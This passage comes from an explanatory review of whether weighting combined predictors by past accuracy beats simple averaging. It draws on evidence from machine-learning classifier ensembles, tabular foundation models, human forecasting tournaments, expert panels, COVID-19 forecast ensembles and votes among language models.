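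CAWPE was also more accurate on 28 of 33 datasets with six or more classes, compared with 53 of 85 datasets with fewer. Large and colleagues suggest that more classes mean fewer cases per class, which makes the accuracy estimates noisier. But they found no clear relationship between the gain from raising the exponent from 1 to 4 and the number of cases, features or classes.

Because of the cross-validation, training CAWPE with five classifiers and ten folds takes about 50 times as long as training one average member. The standard procedure discards the fold models, but Large and Bagnall found that keeping all 50 in the ensemble raised average accuracy from 86.1% to 86.5% and helped on 31 of 39 datasets. The fold models' individual accuracy estimates were about twice as noisy, but averaging over more models made up for the noise. The gain is about as large as the one from replacing a majority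 vote among the simple classifiers with an accuracy-weighted vote.

### Weighting the trees in a random forest

A random forest consists of many decision trees, each trained on cases drawn at random with replacement from the training data. Each tree's sample leaves out about 37% of the cases, and these "out-of-bag" cases can be used to estimate the tree's error rate without cross-validation. The standard forest gives every tree the same weight.

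Researchers have often tried to improve on this. According to *Optimal Weighted Random Forests* (2023), Li and colleagues weighted trees by their out-of-bag accuracy in 2010, and a 2013 method called wRF gives a tree less weight the higher its out-of-bag error. *Improved Weighted Random Forest for Classification Problems* (2020) also weights trees by out-of-bag accuracy. *Adaptive Forests For Classification* (2025) lists more variants, including a 2018 version of wRF that measures accuracy on all the training data and a 2024 method that tunes the weights jointly, mainly for predicting quantities.

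Trees of similar accuracy are hard to tell apart by their out-of-bag results. With 1,000 training cases, each tree has about 370 out-of-bag cases, so a measured accuracy of 75% has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. A gap of four points between two trees could easily be noise. Even if the gap is real, weighting by accuracy barely changes the weights, since a tree with 77% accuracy gets only 5% more weight than one with 73%.

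Counting the cases a tree trained on when measuring its accuracy makes the weights even more alike. If trees fit their own training cases perfectly, out-of-bag accuracies of 73% and 77% become about 90% and 92% on all the data.

### Large pools of tuned models

Modern systems for tabular data, meaning data in rows and columns, often train hundreds of versions of a model with different settings. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built *TabArena*, a benchmark of 51 tabular datasets. For most of its 16 models, they tried the default settings and 200 random ones, then combined each model's versions by greedy selection. CatBoost ranked fourth, but it would have beaten the top three models if the benchmark had used only the best version of each.

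Machine-learning ensembles now rarely use error-rate weights. *Beyond Foundation Models* (2026) describes two usual ways to deploy a set of tuned models: picking the one that does best on validation data or building a greedy ensemble. According to *PSEO* (2025), AutoGluon stacks its models in several layers and uses greedy selection to combine the final outputs.

*Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (Ning, Biloš and colleagues, 2026) compared tuned and equal weights on the same 51 datasets. The study used TabPFN-3, a network trained in advance on many tables, which can predict new rows from a table's labelled rows without further training. The researchers ran it with 96 different settings and combined the predictions in three ways. The table shows the change in error relative to the model's default settings.

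| Way of combining 96 versions | Change in error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | +3.68% | +0.02% to +8.86% |
| Picking the best | −1.25% | −3.41% to +0.07% |
| Greedy selection | −2.44% | −4.75% to −0.80% |

The equal-weight average did worse than the default because versions with randomly chosen settings are worse than the default on average, and nobody had removed the bad ones. The simple averages that do well in economics usually combine forecasts that someone has already screened.

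Ning and colleagues didn't test error-rate weights, but a calculation suggests that they would only partly solve this problem. If half the versions are right 88% of the time and the other half 70%, an exponent of 4 gives each good version 2.5 times the weight of a bad one. The bad half still has 29% of the total weight, whereas greedy selection can give it none. Large and colleagues similarly said that selecting a subset might be better when the pool is large.

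### Six models that make the same mistakes

Tanna, Desai and colleagues (2026) included a simple form of error-rate weights in their study, *Ensembling Tabular Foundation Models*. They combined six pretrained tabular models on 153 classification datasets and compared the results with TabICLv2, the best single model.

| Method | Average accuracy | Compared with TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-level stacking | 88.2% | significantly better |
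| Greedy selection | 88.1% | tied |
| TabICLv2 alone | 88.1% | – |
| Stacking with logistic regression | 88.0% | tied |
| Weights in proportion to validation score | 87.9% | significantly worse |
| Equal weights, after adjusting each model's confidence | 87.9% | significantly worse |

The score-based weights did no better than equal weights. The six models' average accuracies ranged from 84.8% to 88.1%, so weights proportional to accuracy give the worst model 96% as much weight as the best. Raising accuracy to the fourth power would still give it 86% as much. The validation sets were also small for measuring the differences between the models. The median dataset had about 640 validation cases, which gives a standard error of 1.3 percentage points at 88% accuracy, while the best and worst models on a dataset typically differed by about two points.

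Tuned weights could also add little, because the models failed on nearly the same cases. Tanna and colleagues report an average agreement score of 0.86 on which cases the models got right, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. At that score, two models that each get 12% of cases wrong would both be wrong on about 10.5%, and each would be wrong alone on only about 1.5%. Two-level stacking gained 0.18 points over TabICLv2 but took 253 times as long. Several of the models had already seen some of the test datasets, so Tanna and colleagues think the real gain may be smaller.

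Stacking with logistic regression also made the predicted probabilities less reliable. It was about as accurate as TabICLv2 but ranked worst of the six ensembles on log loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. The logistic regression exaggerated the members' confidence. Greedy selection kept the probabilities nearly as reliable as the best single model's, and Tanna and colleagues recommend it as the default.

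Differently tuned versions of one model can be just as redundant. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?* (2026) tested models on noise-free data generated by exact formulas. Greedy selection measurably improved only one of the five model types with reported results, and it usually chose just the single best version. Without noise, differently tuned versions converge on the same function, so their remaining errors are correlated.

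### How much validation data does tuning need?

Tuned weights do best with a large validation set, because a search through many members is more likely to favor some that scored well by luck. Suppose 96 versions are equally good, and for any two of them exactly one is right on 10% of cases. With 4,000 validation cases, the top-scoring version will look about 0.9 percentage points better than it is, and with 500 cases, about 2.5 points better.

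Ning and colleagues measured this effect by reducing the number of validation cases that greedy selection could use, while keeping the 96 versions and their predictions fixed. With all the validation cases, greedy selection cut the error by 2.4% relative to the default. With one eighth of them, its error was 0.4% higher than the default's, but still lower than that of the equal-weight average of all 96 versions.

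Greedy selection can choose poorly even when validation data is plentiful. When Erickson and colleagues combined all the models in TabArena, the ensemble beat every individual model. But the most accurate models didn't always get the most weight, probably because the procedure favours models that do better on validation data than on test data.

When Erickson and colleagues replaced cross-validation with a single held-out set, all their models did much worse. Part of that difference is unrelated to choosing weights, because their cross-validation also averages the eight models trained on different folds.

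*TabPack* (2026), a method that trains many neural networks and combines them by greedy selection, ran into the same limit. Its developers suspected that TabArena's validation sets were too small for it, and they got better results on the classification tasks when they chose members by training loss. A noisy validation score can be a worse guide than a biased training score, although the usual advice is not to select on training loss.

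Another option for small validation sets is to use past accuracy only to choose a shortlist, then weight the classifiers on it equally. *OmicsGBench* (2026), which tests neural networks on biological data, averaged the ten versions with the best validation scores instead of keeping only the top one. The average beat the single best version for most models, though most of the gains were smaller than the variation between folds.

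## Does it pay to weight human forecasters and epidemic models by past accuracy?

The classifiers in most machine-learning ensembles are tested on the same cases, whereas human forecasters usually pick their own questions and most answer only a few. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied a public website where 1,233 volunteers gave probabilities for 104 events in politics, business, military affairs and other fields. The volunteers forecast about ten events each on average, and only 420 forecast ten or more.

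Researchers usually score such forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% scores 0.25.

### Track records on different questions

Weights based on raw average Brier scores can reward forecasters for choosing easy questions. Suppose Ann averages 0.05 on 20 easy questions and Ben averages 0.20 on 20 hard ones. Ann looks four times as accurate, but if the whole crowd averaged 0.04 on Ann's questions and 0.25 on Ben's, only Ben beat the crowd.

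One remedy is to compare people only on questions they share. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly forecasts from many teams for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had the same problem with models that skipped some weeks or states. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) describe its solution in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*. For each pair of models, they divide one model's average score by the other's, using only forecasts that both made. A model's relative score is the geometric mean of these ratios, scaled so that a naive forecast based on the latest figure gets 1.

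Past accuracy is only useful if skill persists, and to some extent it does. Budescu and Chen also analysed professionals' forecasts of euro-area inflation, and checked in each quarter whether a forecaster had made the group's average better or worse. About 31% of the forecasters improved it in more than 80% of quarters, and 36% did so in fewer than 20%. Luck alone would put most people near the middle. But skill at forecasting inflation carried over only weakly to economic growth. About 59% of the forecasters either improved the average for both or worsened it for both, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

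### When do weights reliably beat the simple average?

Huang, Broomell and Golman, in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, give a condition for forecasts of quantities. Let Aᵢⱼ be the average product of the errors of forecasters i and j, so that Aᵢᵢ is forecaster i's mean squared error. A weighted average with weights w then has a mean squared error of:

Σ wᵢwⱼAᵢⱼ, summed over all pairs, including each forecaster paired with themselves

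For the simple average, this is the mean of all the entries of A. Estimated weights depend on the track record, so the error of the weighted average has to be averaged over all the track records that might have occurred. Weighting is more accurate if the result is below the mean for the simple average.

Huang and colleagues illustrate this with two unbiased forecasters whose errors have variances of 1 and 4 and a covariance of 0.4. The simple average has an error variance of (1 + 4 + 0.4 + 0.4)/4 = 1.45. The best weight on the better forecaster is 0.86, which lowers the variance to 0.91, and any weight between 0.5 and 1.21 gives a lower variance than the simple average. A weight estimated from ten past forecasts by each forecaster typically misses the best one by about 0.18, so it would usually fall inside that range.

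The difficulty is that a user with only ten forecasts doesn't know the range. Huang and colleagues therefore propose a test that starts by assuming the simple average is better:

1. Estimate the forecasters' biases, variances and covariances from the track record, and compute the proposed weights.
2. Consider all the true values under which the simple average would beat those weights. Find the ones that make the observed record most likely.
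3. Calculate how often those true values would produce a record at least as unlikely as the observed one. If the answer is below 5%, use the weights.

On ten simulated forecasts from each of the two forecasters above, the result was 34%, so the test, which is designed to be cautious, kept the simple average even though weighting was actually much better.

They compared it with cross-validation in simulations with five forecasters. In half the trials equal weights were best, and in the other half the best weights ranged from about 0.44 to 0.06. The table shows the results for four weighting schemes whose weights tended to differ clearly from equal weights.

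| Past forecasts per person | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose weights when the simple average was better: test | 7.5% | 8.7% | 4.6% | 2.4% |
| Same: cross-validation | 20.2% | 15.6% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| Chose weights when they were better: test | 52.8% | 82.9% | 98.7% | 99.9% |
| Same: cross-validation | 62.5% | 73.9% | 84.9% | 91.0% |

With 32 forecasts per person, cross-validation selected weights in a fifth of the cases where the simple average was better. The test cut that to 7.5%, but it also failed to select weights in nearly half the cases where they would have helped. The test was much less reliable for schemes that stay close to equal weights, though the choice hardly matters for those.

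Huang and colleagues then applied the test to the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. Tuned weights became trustworthy after about 32 forecasts per person for inflation and 48 for unemployment, or 8 and 12 years at one forecast a quarter. These figures are probably too low for real use. The analysis left out the crisis years 2008 and 2009, and it split the forecasts into training and test sets at random, so the weights could use forecasts made after the ones they were tested on.

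### Scoring a judge by the crowd's accuracy

Budescu and Chen suspected that a person's own accuracy is a poor basis for weights because forecasters tend to be right and wrong together. Nearly everyone scores well on an easy event and badly on a surprise, so scores differ little from person to person. Their contribution-weighted model instead measures how much worse the group does without each person, as described earlier for classifiers, and averages this over the past events the person answered. People with a negative contribution get no weight, and the others are weighted in proportion to their contributions.

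An earlier version of the paper, *Identifying expertise and using it to extract the Wisdom of the Crowds*, gives an example in which nine people give an event a 20% chance, a tenth gives it 70%, and it happens. Including the tenth person raises the average forecast from 20% to 25% and improves the crowd's Brier score from 0.8² = 0.64 to 0.75² = 0.5625, so that person's contribution is 0.0775.

Now take an easy event that also happens, to which nine people give 90% and the tenth gives 95%. The tenth person's own Brier score is excellent, 0.0025 compared with 0.09 on the hard event. But the crowd's score improves only from 0.01 to 0.009, so the contribution is about 80 times smaller. In a large crowd of n people, a contribution to the Brier score is approximately:

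2 × (outcome − crowd's forecast) × (person's forecast − crowd's forecast) / n

A forecaster's contribution is large when the crowd is badly wrong and they differ from it in the right direction. Someone who always agrees with the crowd contributes nothing, however accurate they are.

Contribution weights depend on everyone else's forecasts, so they are not error-rate weights. They partly account for shared mistakes without requiring a covariance estimate for every pair of forecasters.

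Budescu and Chen tested the schemes on one event at a time, computing the weights from the other events. Their score is 100 minus 100 times the Brier score, so higher is better and a constant forecast of 50% gets 75.

| Combined forecast | Mean score | Median score | Worst event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution weights | 88.3 | 91.9 | 39.9 |
| Equal weights, positive contributors only | 86.5 | 89.6 | 39.5 |
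| Equal weights, 420 active judges | 83.7 | 87.5 | 41.6 |
| Equal weights, all 1,233 judges | 83.6 | 87.6 | 42.8 |
| Accuracy weights, best 220 judges | 80.1 | 89.2 | 9.5 |
| Accuracy weights, 420 active judges | 77.4 | 82.8 | 25.3 |

Contribution weights closed 28% of the gap between the equal-weight score and a perfect one. About 60% of that gain came from choosing whom to include and the rest from weighting them. Weighting by each person's own accuracy did worse than equal weighting. The version restricted to the best 220 judges did better than equal weights on the median event, but a few very poor forecasts lowered its average. A score of 9.5 means the combined forecast put about 95% on the wrong outcome, probably because a few confident people held much of the weight.

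The size of the gain depends on the scoring rule. With a logarithmic score, contribution weights closed only 7% of the gap.

Budescu and Chen then applied the model to 90 new events in early 2012, updating the weights as each event resolved. Contribution weights scored 87.9 on average, against 83.6 for equal weights, and scored higher on 71 of the 90 events. They did worse on the 16 economic events, with 78.6 against 83.7. This second test did not include accuracy weights.

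### Accuracy weights in the geopolitical tournaments

A larger test used data from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a forecasting tournament run by the US intelligence community's research agency from 2011 to 2015. The project randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, with or without training in probability. Chen, Lakshmikanth and colleagues compared the same three kinds of weights for people who had answered at least 20 questions in *Good Judgment Project and the Contribution Weighted Model*.

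| Group | Equal weights | Accuracy weights | Contribution weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13, alone, untrained | 88.0 | 90.7 | 94.1 |
| 2012–13, alone, trained | 90.6 | 92.8 | 96.6 |
| 2012–13, teams, untrained | 90.8 | 93.4 | 95.2 |
| 2012–13, teams, trained | 93.1 | 95.2 | 97.2 |
| 2013–14, alone, untrained | 89.8 | 91.8 | 93.7 |
| 2013–14, alone, trained | 90.7 | 92.4 | 93.3 |
| 2013–14, teams | 95.3 | 95.7 | 95.8 |
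| 2013–14, teams with a coach | 95.1 | 95.1 | 95.7 |

Accuracy weights beat equal weights in seven of the eight groups and did slightly worse in the last. This contradicts the earlier finding that accuracy weights do harm, perhaps partly because the track records were longer. For people working alone, accuracy weights closed between 18% and 24% of the gap to a perfect score. For teams in the second year, they added almost nothing. Team members can share what they know before they forecast, which leaves less for any weighting to improve.

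Contribution weights performed best in all eight groups, but Chen and Budescu developed that model, and no independent team ran the comparison. Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016), in *Validating the Contribution-Weighted Model*, also report that it still performed well with hypothetical malicious forecasters in the crowd, and with fewer judges and shorter records.

### Noise, bias and information

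*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, is another analysis of the tournament that explains which errors accuracy weights do and don't fix. It splits forecasting error into noise (random variation unrelated to the outcome), bias (a systematic tendency to forecast too high or too low) and missing information.

Averaging forecasts helps mainly by reducing noise. For untrained people working alone, 30 days before the outcome, noise reduction improved the expected Brier score by 0.07. But the simple average also added bias and lost information, which worsened the score by 0.02 and left a net gain of 0.05. One reason for this loss is that probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, so errors in near-certain forecasts mostly pull the average towards 50%.

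An average of forecasts, with any weights, can't be more confident than the most confident forecast in it. Suppose ten people each know a different fact that points towards an event, and each gives it a 70% chance. Together they have grounds for more than 70%, but every set of weights gives exactly 70%. Recalibrating the average can raise it above 70%. This converts the average to an unbounded scale, multiplies it by one number and adds another, both learned from past questions, and converts the result back to a probability. Multiplying by 2 and adding 0 turns 70% into 85%.

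Satopää and colleagues tested three additions to a simple average taken on that unbounded scale. One dropped older forecasts and another recalibrated the result. The third weighted people by their accuracy and by how often they updated their forecasts, each raised to a power fitted to the data. Large and colleagues also weighted classifiers by accuracy raised to a power.

Weighting forecasters by past accuracy and updating reduced noise and some bias, and captured some information that the unweighted average missed. But recalibration alone did about as well as any combination of the three, or better, so knowing who had been accurate added little once the crowd's forecast was suitably confident.

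The results for the project's "superforecasters" also suggest that selecting forecasters can make weighting them unnecessary, much as it does for published economic forecasts. Each year, the project gave this title to the top 2% of forecasters and let them work together the following year. They were by far the most accurate group, although some of their advantage may come from teamwork. A plain average of their forecasts did as well as methods that used past performance, except shortly before the outcome.

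### The best few or the whole crowd?

A handful of the best forecasters might be enough. In Budescu and Chen's inflation data, the simple average of the six top contributors scored 62.6, compared with 61.0 for weighting everyone with a positive record by contribution and 57.9 for weighting the whole panel equally. But six was the best of many group sizes they examined, so its lead is partly luck. Groups of fewer than three scored below the equal-weight average.

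Evidence from Metaculus, a public forecasting website, is less favourable to small groups. Its community prediction is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. In one comparison of 1,033 yes-or-no questions with at least 50 forecasters each, the prediction was recalculated using only the 5 to 30 people with the best reputation before the question opened.

- The best five did worse on average than everyone else combined.
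- The best 30 beat everyone else combined on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters, but not on larger ones.
- No small group clearly beat the full crowd, and on questions with at least 100 forecasters the small groups did worse.
- Removing the people with the lowest reputation made the crowd slightly worse.

Reputation on Metaculus reflects participation as well as accuracy, and newcomers start with a low score. Excluding the lowest-scoring forecasters may therefore remove new people instead of bad forecasters. Small groups' forecasts also become outdated on questions that stay open for months, because fewer people update them.

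Metaculus also made a second prediction, which included the whole crowd, weighted people by past performance and pushed the result towards 0 or 1. It beat the other methods in most comparisons, which shows that track records can help even when no one is excluded. How much the weights contributed is unclear, because the push towards 0 or 1 is a form of recalibration, and recalibration accounted for most of the improvement in the tournament data.

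### Expert panels with test questions

Tournament organisers can wait for questions to resolve before scoring forecasters, but a panel estimating the risk of a volcanic eruption or a nuclear accident often can't wait, so its experts have no usable track record. The classical model, which the risk analyst Roger Cooke developed with colleagues from 1988, creates one by asking the experts extra questions from their own field whose answers the organisers know but the experts don't. For each quantity, the experts give a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

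An expert's weight is the product of a calibration score and an information score. The calibration score measures how plausibly a perfectly calibrated expert would produce the observed pattern of hits and misses. The information score is higher for narrower ranges. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight.

The calibration score falls steeply as more true values land outside an expert's ranges. Suppose three experts each answer ten test questions, and their hits and misses are each split evenly above and below their middle estimates. An expert whose ranges contain all ten true values scores 0.55. One with four misses scores 0.10, and one with six scores 0.002. If their ranges are equally narrow, the first expert gets about 300 times the weight of the third, based on ten questions. Budescu and Chen report the criticism that such schemes give a few people too much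 weight and produce extreme forecasts, especially if the test questions differ from the real ones.

Supporters and critics have argued for years about whether Cooke's weights beat equal weights on new questions. The answers to the real questions are rarely available, so researchers use some of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to score them. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) reviews several such attempts, which used a database of past panels published in 2008. Budescu and Chen cite two early comparisons in which Cooke's weights generally beat both equal weights and the best expert.

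Testing weights by leaving out one question at a time puts any weights based on performance at a disadvantage, especially when the record is short. Suppose two experts each get eight of ten questions right but miss different ones. When a question that only the first expert missed is left out, the first has eight of the other nine right and the second has seven. The first expert therefore gets more weight on the question they got wrong. This bias may also have hurt the accuracy weights in Budescu and Chen's first test.

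Later tests held back about a fifth of the questions from 33 panels from 2006 to 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 test questions. Cooke's weights beat equal weights on the product of calibration and information in 26 of the 33 panels. A result that lopsided would occur about one time in a thousand if the two methods were equally good. But equal weights were better calibrated on the held-back questions, and Cooke's weights won because their ranges were much narrower. Someone who mainly wants to avoid surprises could therefore prefer equal weights.

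A 2017 report by the US National Academies recommended Cooke's approach for estimating the cost of carbon emissions. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, McBride and colleagues still describe disagreement about how best to collect and combine expert estimates.

### COVID-19 cases and deaths

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub tested weights based on past performance under harder conditions, because its models' relative accuracy changed quickly. Each team submitted a forecast distribution for the next four weeks as a set of quantiles. The Hub's main ensemble took the median of the teams' values at each quantile, giving every team equal weight. A median limits the damage from extreme forecasts, such as those some models produced in February 2021, when Ohio's data contained a large spike of deaths that officials later moved to earlier dates.

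Ray and colleagues compared this with a weighted median of the ten models with the best relative scores over the previous 12 weeks. A model's weight was proportional to:

exp(−θ × relative score)

When θ is 0, the ten models count equally. When it is 5, a model with a relative score of 0.7 gets 4.5 times the weight of one that scores 1. The formula weights models by past error and has one tuned setting, θ, which the Hub's researchers chose each week to give the ensemble the best score over the same 12 weeks. Unlike Karami and colleagues, they used only the data available at the time.

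While the researchers were developing the methods, up to April 2021, the weighted ensembles beat the equal-weight median for both cases and deaths. They then fixed the methods and tested them on new forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022. The weighted median still beat the equal-weight median for deaths in nearly every week, but it did worse for cases.

Deaths follow cases by a few weeks, so models can use recent cases to anticipate a turn in deaths. A few models did this consistently well, and they received more weight. Cases have no such early signal. In July 2021, only one model predicted the rapid growth of the Delta wave, and it had by far the best score. It then predicted continued growth as the wave was fading, and within weeks it had the worst score. Its weight rose just as its accuracy collapsed. The same thing happened with another model in the Omicron wave of January 2022.

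Ray and colleagues calculated the best weights for each week after the outcomes were known, to see what perfect weighting could achieve. Each week's best weights were only weakly related to the next week's, so a model's recent success is a poor guide to how much weight to give it now.

Capping any one model's weight at 20% to 30% greatly improved the ensemble's case forecasts, mostly around the peaks. A 10% cap, which gives the ten models equal weights, was worse for both cases and deaths. The researchers chose these caps after seeing the results, so the gain is less certain than the results for the fixed methods. From January 2022, the Hub capped weights at 30%.

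The Hub adopted the weighted median for deaths in November 2021. From the same month, it used the equal-weight median for cases and hospital admissions, according to *Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting* (2025). Neither method corrects for near-duplicate models, which Dudley and Eisenberg consider the main weakness of epidemic ensembles.

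The advantage for deaths didn't carry over to a sister project covering 32 European countries, where the weighted ensembles were worse than the equal-weight median for both cases and deaths. About half of the European models covered only a few countries, so in many places the weighted ensemble combined forecasts from only a few of its ten chosen models. Ray and colleagues suggest that including every model, or setting weights separately for groups of countries with the same forecasters, might solve this.

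## Does accuracy weighting improve votes among language models?

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. One way to get a more reliable answer is to ask the model several times and take the most common answer, which researchers call self-consistency. Another is to combine votes from several models, or from one model given several differently worded prompts. Past accuracy can guide the weights only if the voters differ in accuracy, which is usually true of different models and prompts but not of repeated answers to the same prompt.

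### Repeated answers to one prompt

If we ask a model each of 500 questions eight times, its third answers are as reliable on average as its seventh, since the same model gave both in reply to the same prompt. Any better record for the third answers is due to luck. Ai and colleagues prove that a majority vote is the best possible rule for equally accurate voters whose errors are independent.

When a model answers the same question repeatedly, its errors are far from independent, because a model that finds a question hard tends to keep getting it wrong. In *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, was right 79.2% of the time with one answer and 81.9% with a majority vote of 32. If the errors had been independent, the vote would have been right almost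 every time. The error correlation was 0.59, so the 32 answers were worth about 1.7 independent ones. Weights can't recover the lost accuracy, because the answers are all equally likely to be right and equally correlated.

Yu and colleagues tested weighted votes in 60 settings, using five models on 12 benchmarks. They weighted each of the eight answers by the accuracy of the answers in that position. This changed the vote's accuracy by between −0.7 and +1.8 percentage points. They computed the weights from the same questions they used to measure the vote's accuracy, so even the gains are probably due to chance.

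### Different prompts for one model

In another test, they gave the model eight differently structured prompts for each question, such as one that asks for an algebraic solution and one that asks for an estimate. This lowered the correlation between answers in 55 of the 60 settings, by 16% on average. The accuracy of an unweighted vote hardly changed, but the prompts now differed in quality, so the weights could favor the better ones.

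In seven settings the prompts' accuracies varied widely, with a standard deviation of more than 22.5% of the mean (more than 13.5 points for prompts that average 60%). Accuracy weights beat the plain vote by an average of 4.4 points in these seven settings and 1.1 points in the other 53.

The gain in the 53 settings came entirely from breaking ties. For three votes to outweigh five, the standard deviation of the eight weights must be at least 26% of their mean, and none of these settings reached that. The weights could therefore change the result only when the votes split four to four, where the plain vote gets half credit.

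All these gains are biased upward because Yu and colleagues again set the weights on the evaluation questions. The bias is probably small in the seven unequal settings, where the differences between prompts were several times larger than the noise from 300 to 500 questions. It matters more for a gain of 1.1 points. On hard tasks, the scoring may also favour weighting, because it counts all wrong answers as the same answer. In a real vote, wrong answers often differ, so the right answer can win with less than half the votes.

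When one model answers the same prompt several times, past accuracy gives every answer the same weight, but the model's stated confidence might help tell them apart. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) collected 16 answers per question from GPT-4.1-nano on eight classification tasks. Weighting each answer by its reported confidence beat a majority vote, and a score from 0 to 10 worked better than three verbal levels. This depends on the reported confidence being sensible. In *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026), confidence weights did worse than a simple vote on one of two collections of arguments. Llama 3B often reported a certainty of 0, which implies a guess, even though it did better than its baseline.

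### Different models without an answer key

Ai and colleagues studied votes among different models. If the accuracies are known, their best rule is the log-odds weight with the extra term for more than two options. That formula assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the options, so they shuffle the order of the options for each question. Shuffling keeps a model's bias toward option "A" from distorting the vote, but two models can still choose the same plausible wrong answer.

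Ai and colleagues also developed methods that need no known correct answers, only a record of how the models' answers relate to one another. One is based on "surprising popularity", a rule for human crowds that picks the answer with more votes than the voters' other answers would predict. They prove that this rule does worse than a majority vote on average if models err independently, and they propose an inverted version.

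With two options, the inverted rule is equivalent to a weighted vote. A model's weight is 1 plus the average of (2 × agreement rate − 1) across the other models. In the paper's example, two models are always right and two guess at random. The two perfect models always agree with each other, and every other pair agrees half the time. Each perfect model therefore gets a weight of 1.33 and each guessing model gets 1, so the perfect pair wins every two-to-two split. The inverted rule is always right in this example, while a majority vote is right 87.5% of the time.

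The other two methods estimate the models' accuracies and then apply log-odds weights. One chooses the accuracies that best fit how often the models agree, and the other scores each model against the inverted rule's answers. All of these methods give more weight to models that agree with others, so copies of one model would raise each other's weights.

The table shows the accuracy of four models, GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama 3.1-8B and Phi-4, on three tasks. In UltraFeedback, the models judge which of two responses is better. MMLU is a four-option knowledge test. In ARMMAN, they predict whether a mother in an Indian health programme will listen to her next automated call.

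| Method | UltraFeedback | MMLU | ARMMAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.2% | 89.3% | 85.2% |
| Dawid–Skene | 73.1% | 90.1% | 85.5% |
| Inverted surprising popularity | 73.3% | 90.0% | 85.8% |
| Log-odds weights, estimated accuracies | 73.7% | 90.4% | 85.8% |
| Best single model | 73.1% | 91.0% | 85.3% |

The estimated weights beat the majority vote by 0.5 to 1.5 points. On MMLU the best single model still did better than the weighted vote, though a user without known answers couldn't tell which model that was. The gains were often larger with weaker models. When GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4o on UltraFeedback, the majority vote fell to 68.0% and the log-odds weights to about 71%.

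Much of the benefit may come from ignoring the weakest voter. On UltraFeedback and ARMMAN, replacing the Llama model with one an eighth of its size left the accuracy of the weighted vote unchanged to two decimal places. The Llama vote therefore probably never affected the result, which would make the weighted vote a majority vote of the other three models.

Adding weak models lowered accuracy even when votes were weighted. On UltraFeedback, the best of the three methods scored 72.4% with all eight models, compared with 73.7% with only the four strong models. If errors were independent and the accuracies exact, extra voters could never lower the accuracy of a log-odds-weighted vote, so at least one of those assumptions failed.

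### When does a weaker model help a stronger one?

*Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (Ali, 2026) derives a formula for the gain from adding a weaker model to a stronger one. Each model answers every question 24 times. Each of the weaker model's answers counts x times as much as one of the stronger model's, and the answer with the largest total wins. If each model answered only once, the one with more weight would win every disagreement, but with 24 answers, a weaker model that gives mostly the same answer can outvote a stronger one whose answers are split.

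The gain depends mainly on the questions that exactly one model gets right on its own:

- The rescue share, r, is the share of questions that only the weaker model gets right.
- The damage share is the share that only the stronger model gets right. It always equals r plus the accuracy gap between the models.

If the vote turns a fraction a of the rescue questions from wrong to right, and a fraction b of the damage questions from right to wrong, then:

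gain ≈ a × r − b × (r + gap)

This leaves out the few questions on which the vote changes the result even though both models were right or both wrong. The rescue share itself depends on the stronger model's accuracy p, the weaker model's accuracy q and their error correlation:

r = q × (1 − p) × (1 − adjusted correlation)

The adjusted correlation is the error correlation φ between two models divided by the highest φ their accuracies allow. Without this adjustment, models of very different accuracy can look more complementary than they are.

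Ali fitted a and b on 3,000 questions from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level multiple-choice test, using all 45 pairs of ten open-weight models. With x set to two thirds, a was 0.338 and b was 0.165. Under these values, the weaker model helps only if its rescue share is at least about as large as the accuracy gap. Two pairs show the difference:

- Gemma-4-31B is right 69.0% of the time and Qwen3.6-27B 67.9%, with an adjusted correlation of 0.66. The rescue share is 7.2%, the gap is 1.1 points, and the formula predicts a gain of 1.1 points. The actual gain was 1.5.
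- Gemma-4-31B and GLM-4.7-Flash, which is right 53.2% of the time, have an adjusted correlation of 0.74. The rescue share is 4.3%, the gap is 15.8 points, and the formula predicts a loss of 1.9 points.

Error-rate weights would not prevent the loss in the second pair. Weighting by raw accuracy gives GLM 77% of Gemma's weight, and the log-odds formula for ten options gives it 78%. Ali's formula predicts a loss even at two thirds.

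Ali then kept a and b fixed and tested the formula on two other sets of questions. One was GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions. The other had 98 questions from digital-forensics challenges, in which the models had to investigate disk images and network traffic with software tools.

| Test | Pairs that gained at a weight of two thirds | Rank correlation between predicted and actual gain |
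|---|---|---|
| SuperGPQA (used for fitting) | 20 of 45 | 0.84 |
| GPQA Diamond | 11 of 45 | 0.51 |
| Digital forensics | 7 of 45 | 0.84 |

The formula ranks pairs better than it predicts the size of the gain. On GPQA Diamond, its typical error was 1.9 points, slightly worse than the 1.7 from always predicting no gain. The unadjusted error correlation had almost no predictive value on any test. The 45 pairs come from the same ten models, so they are not independent.

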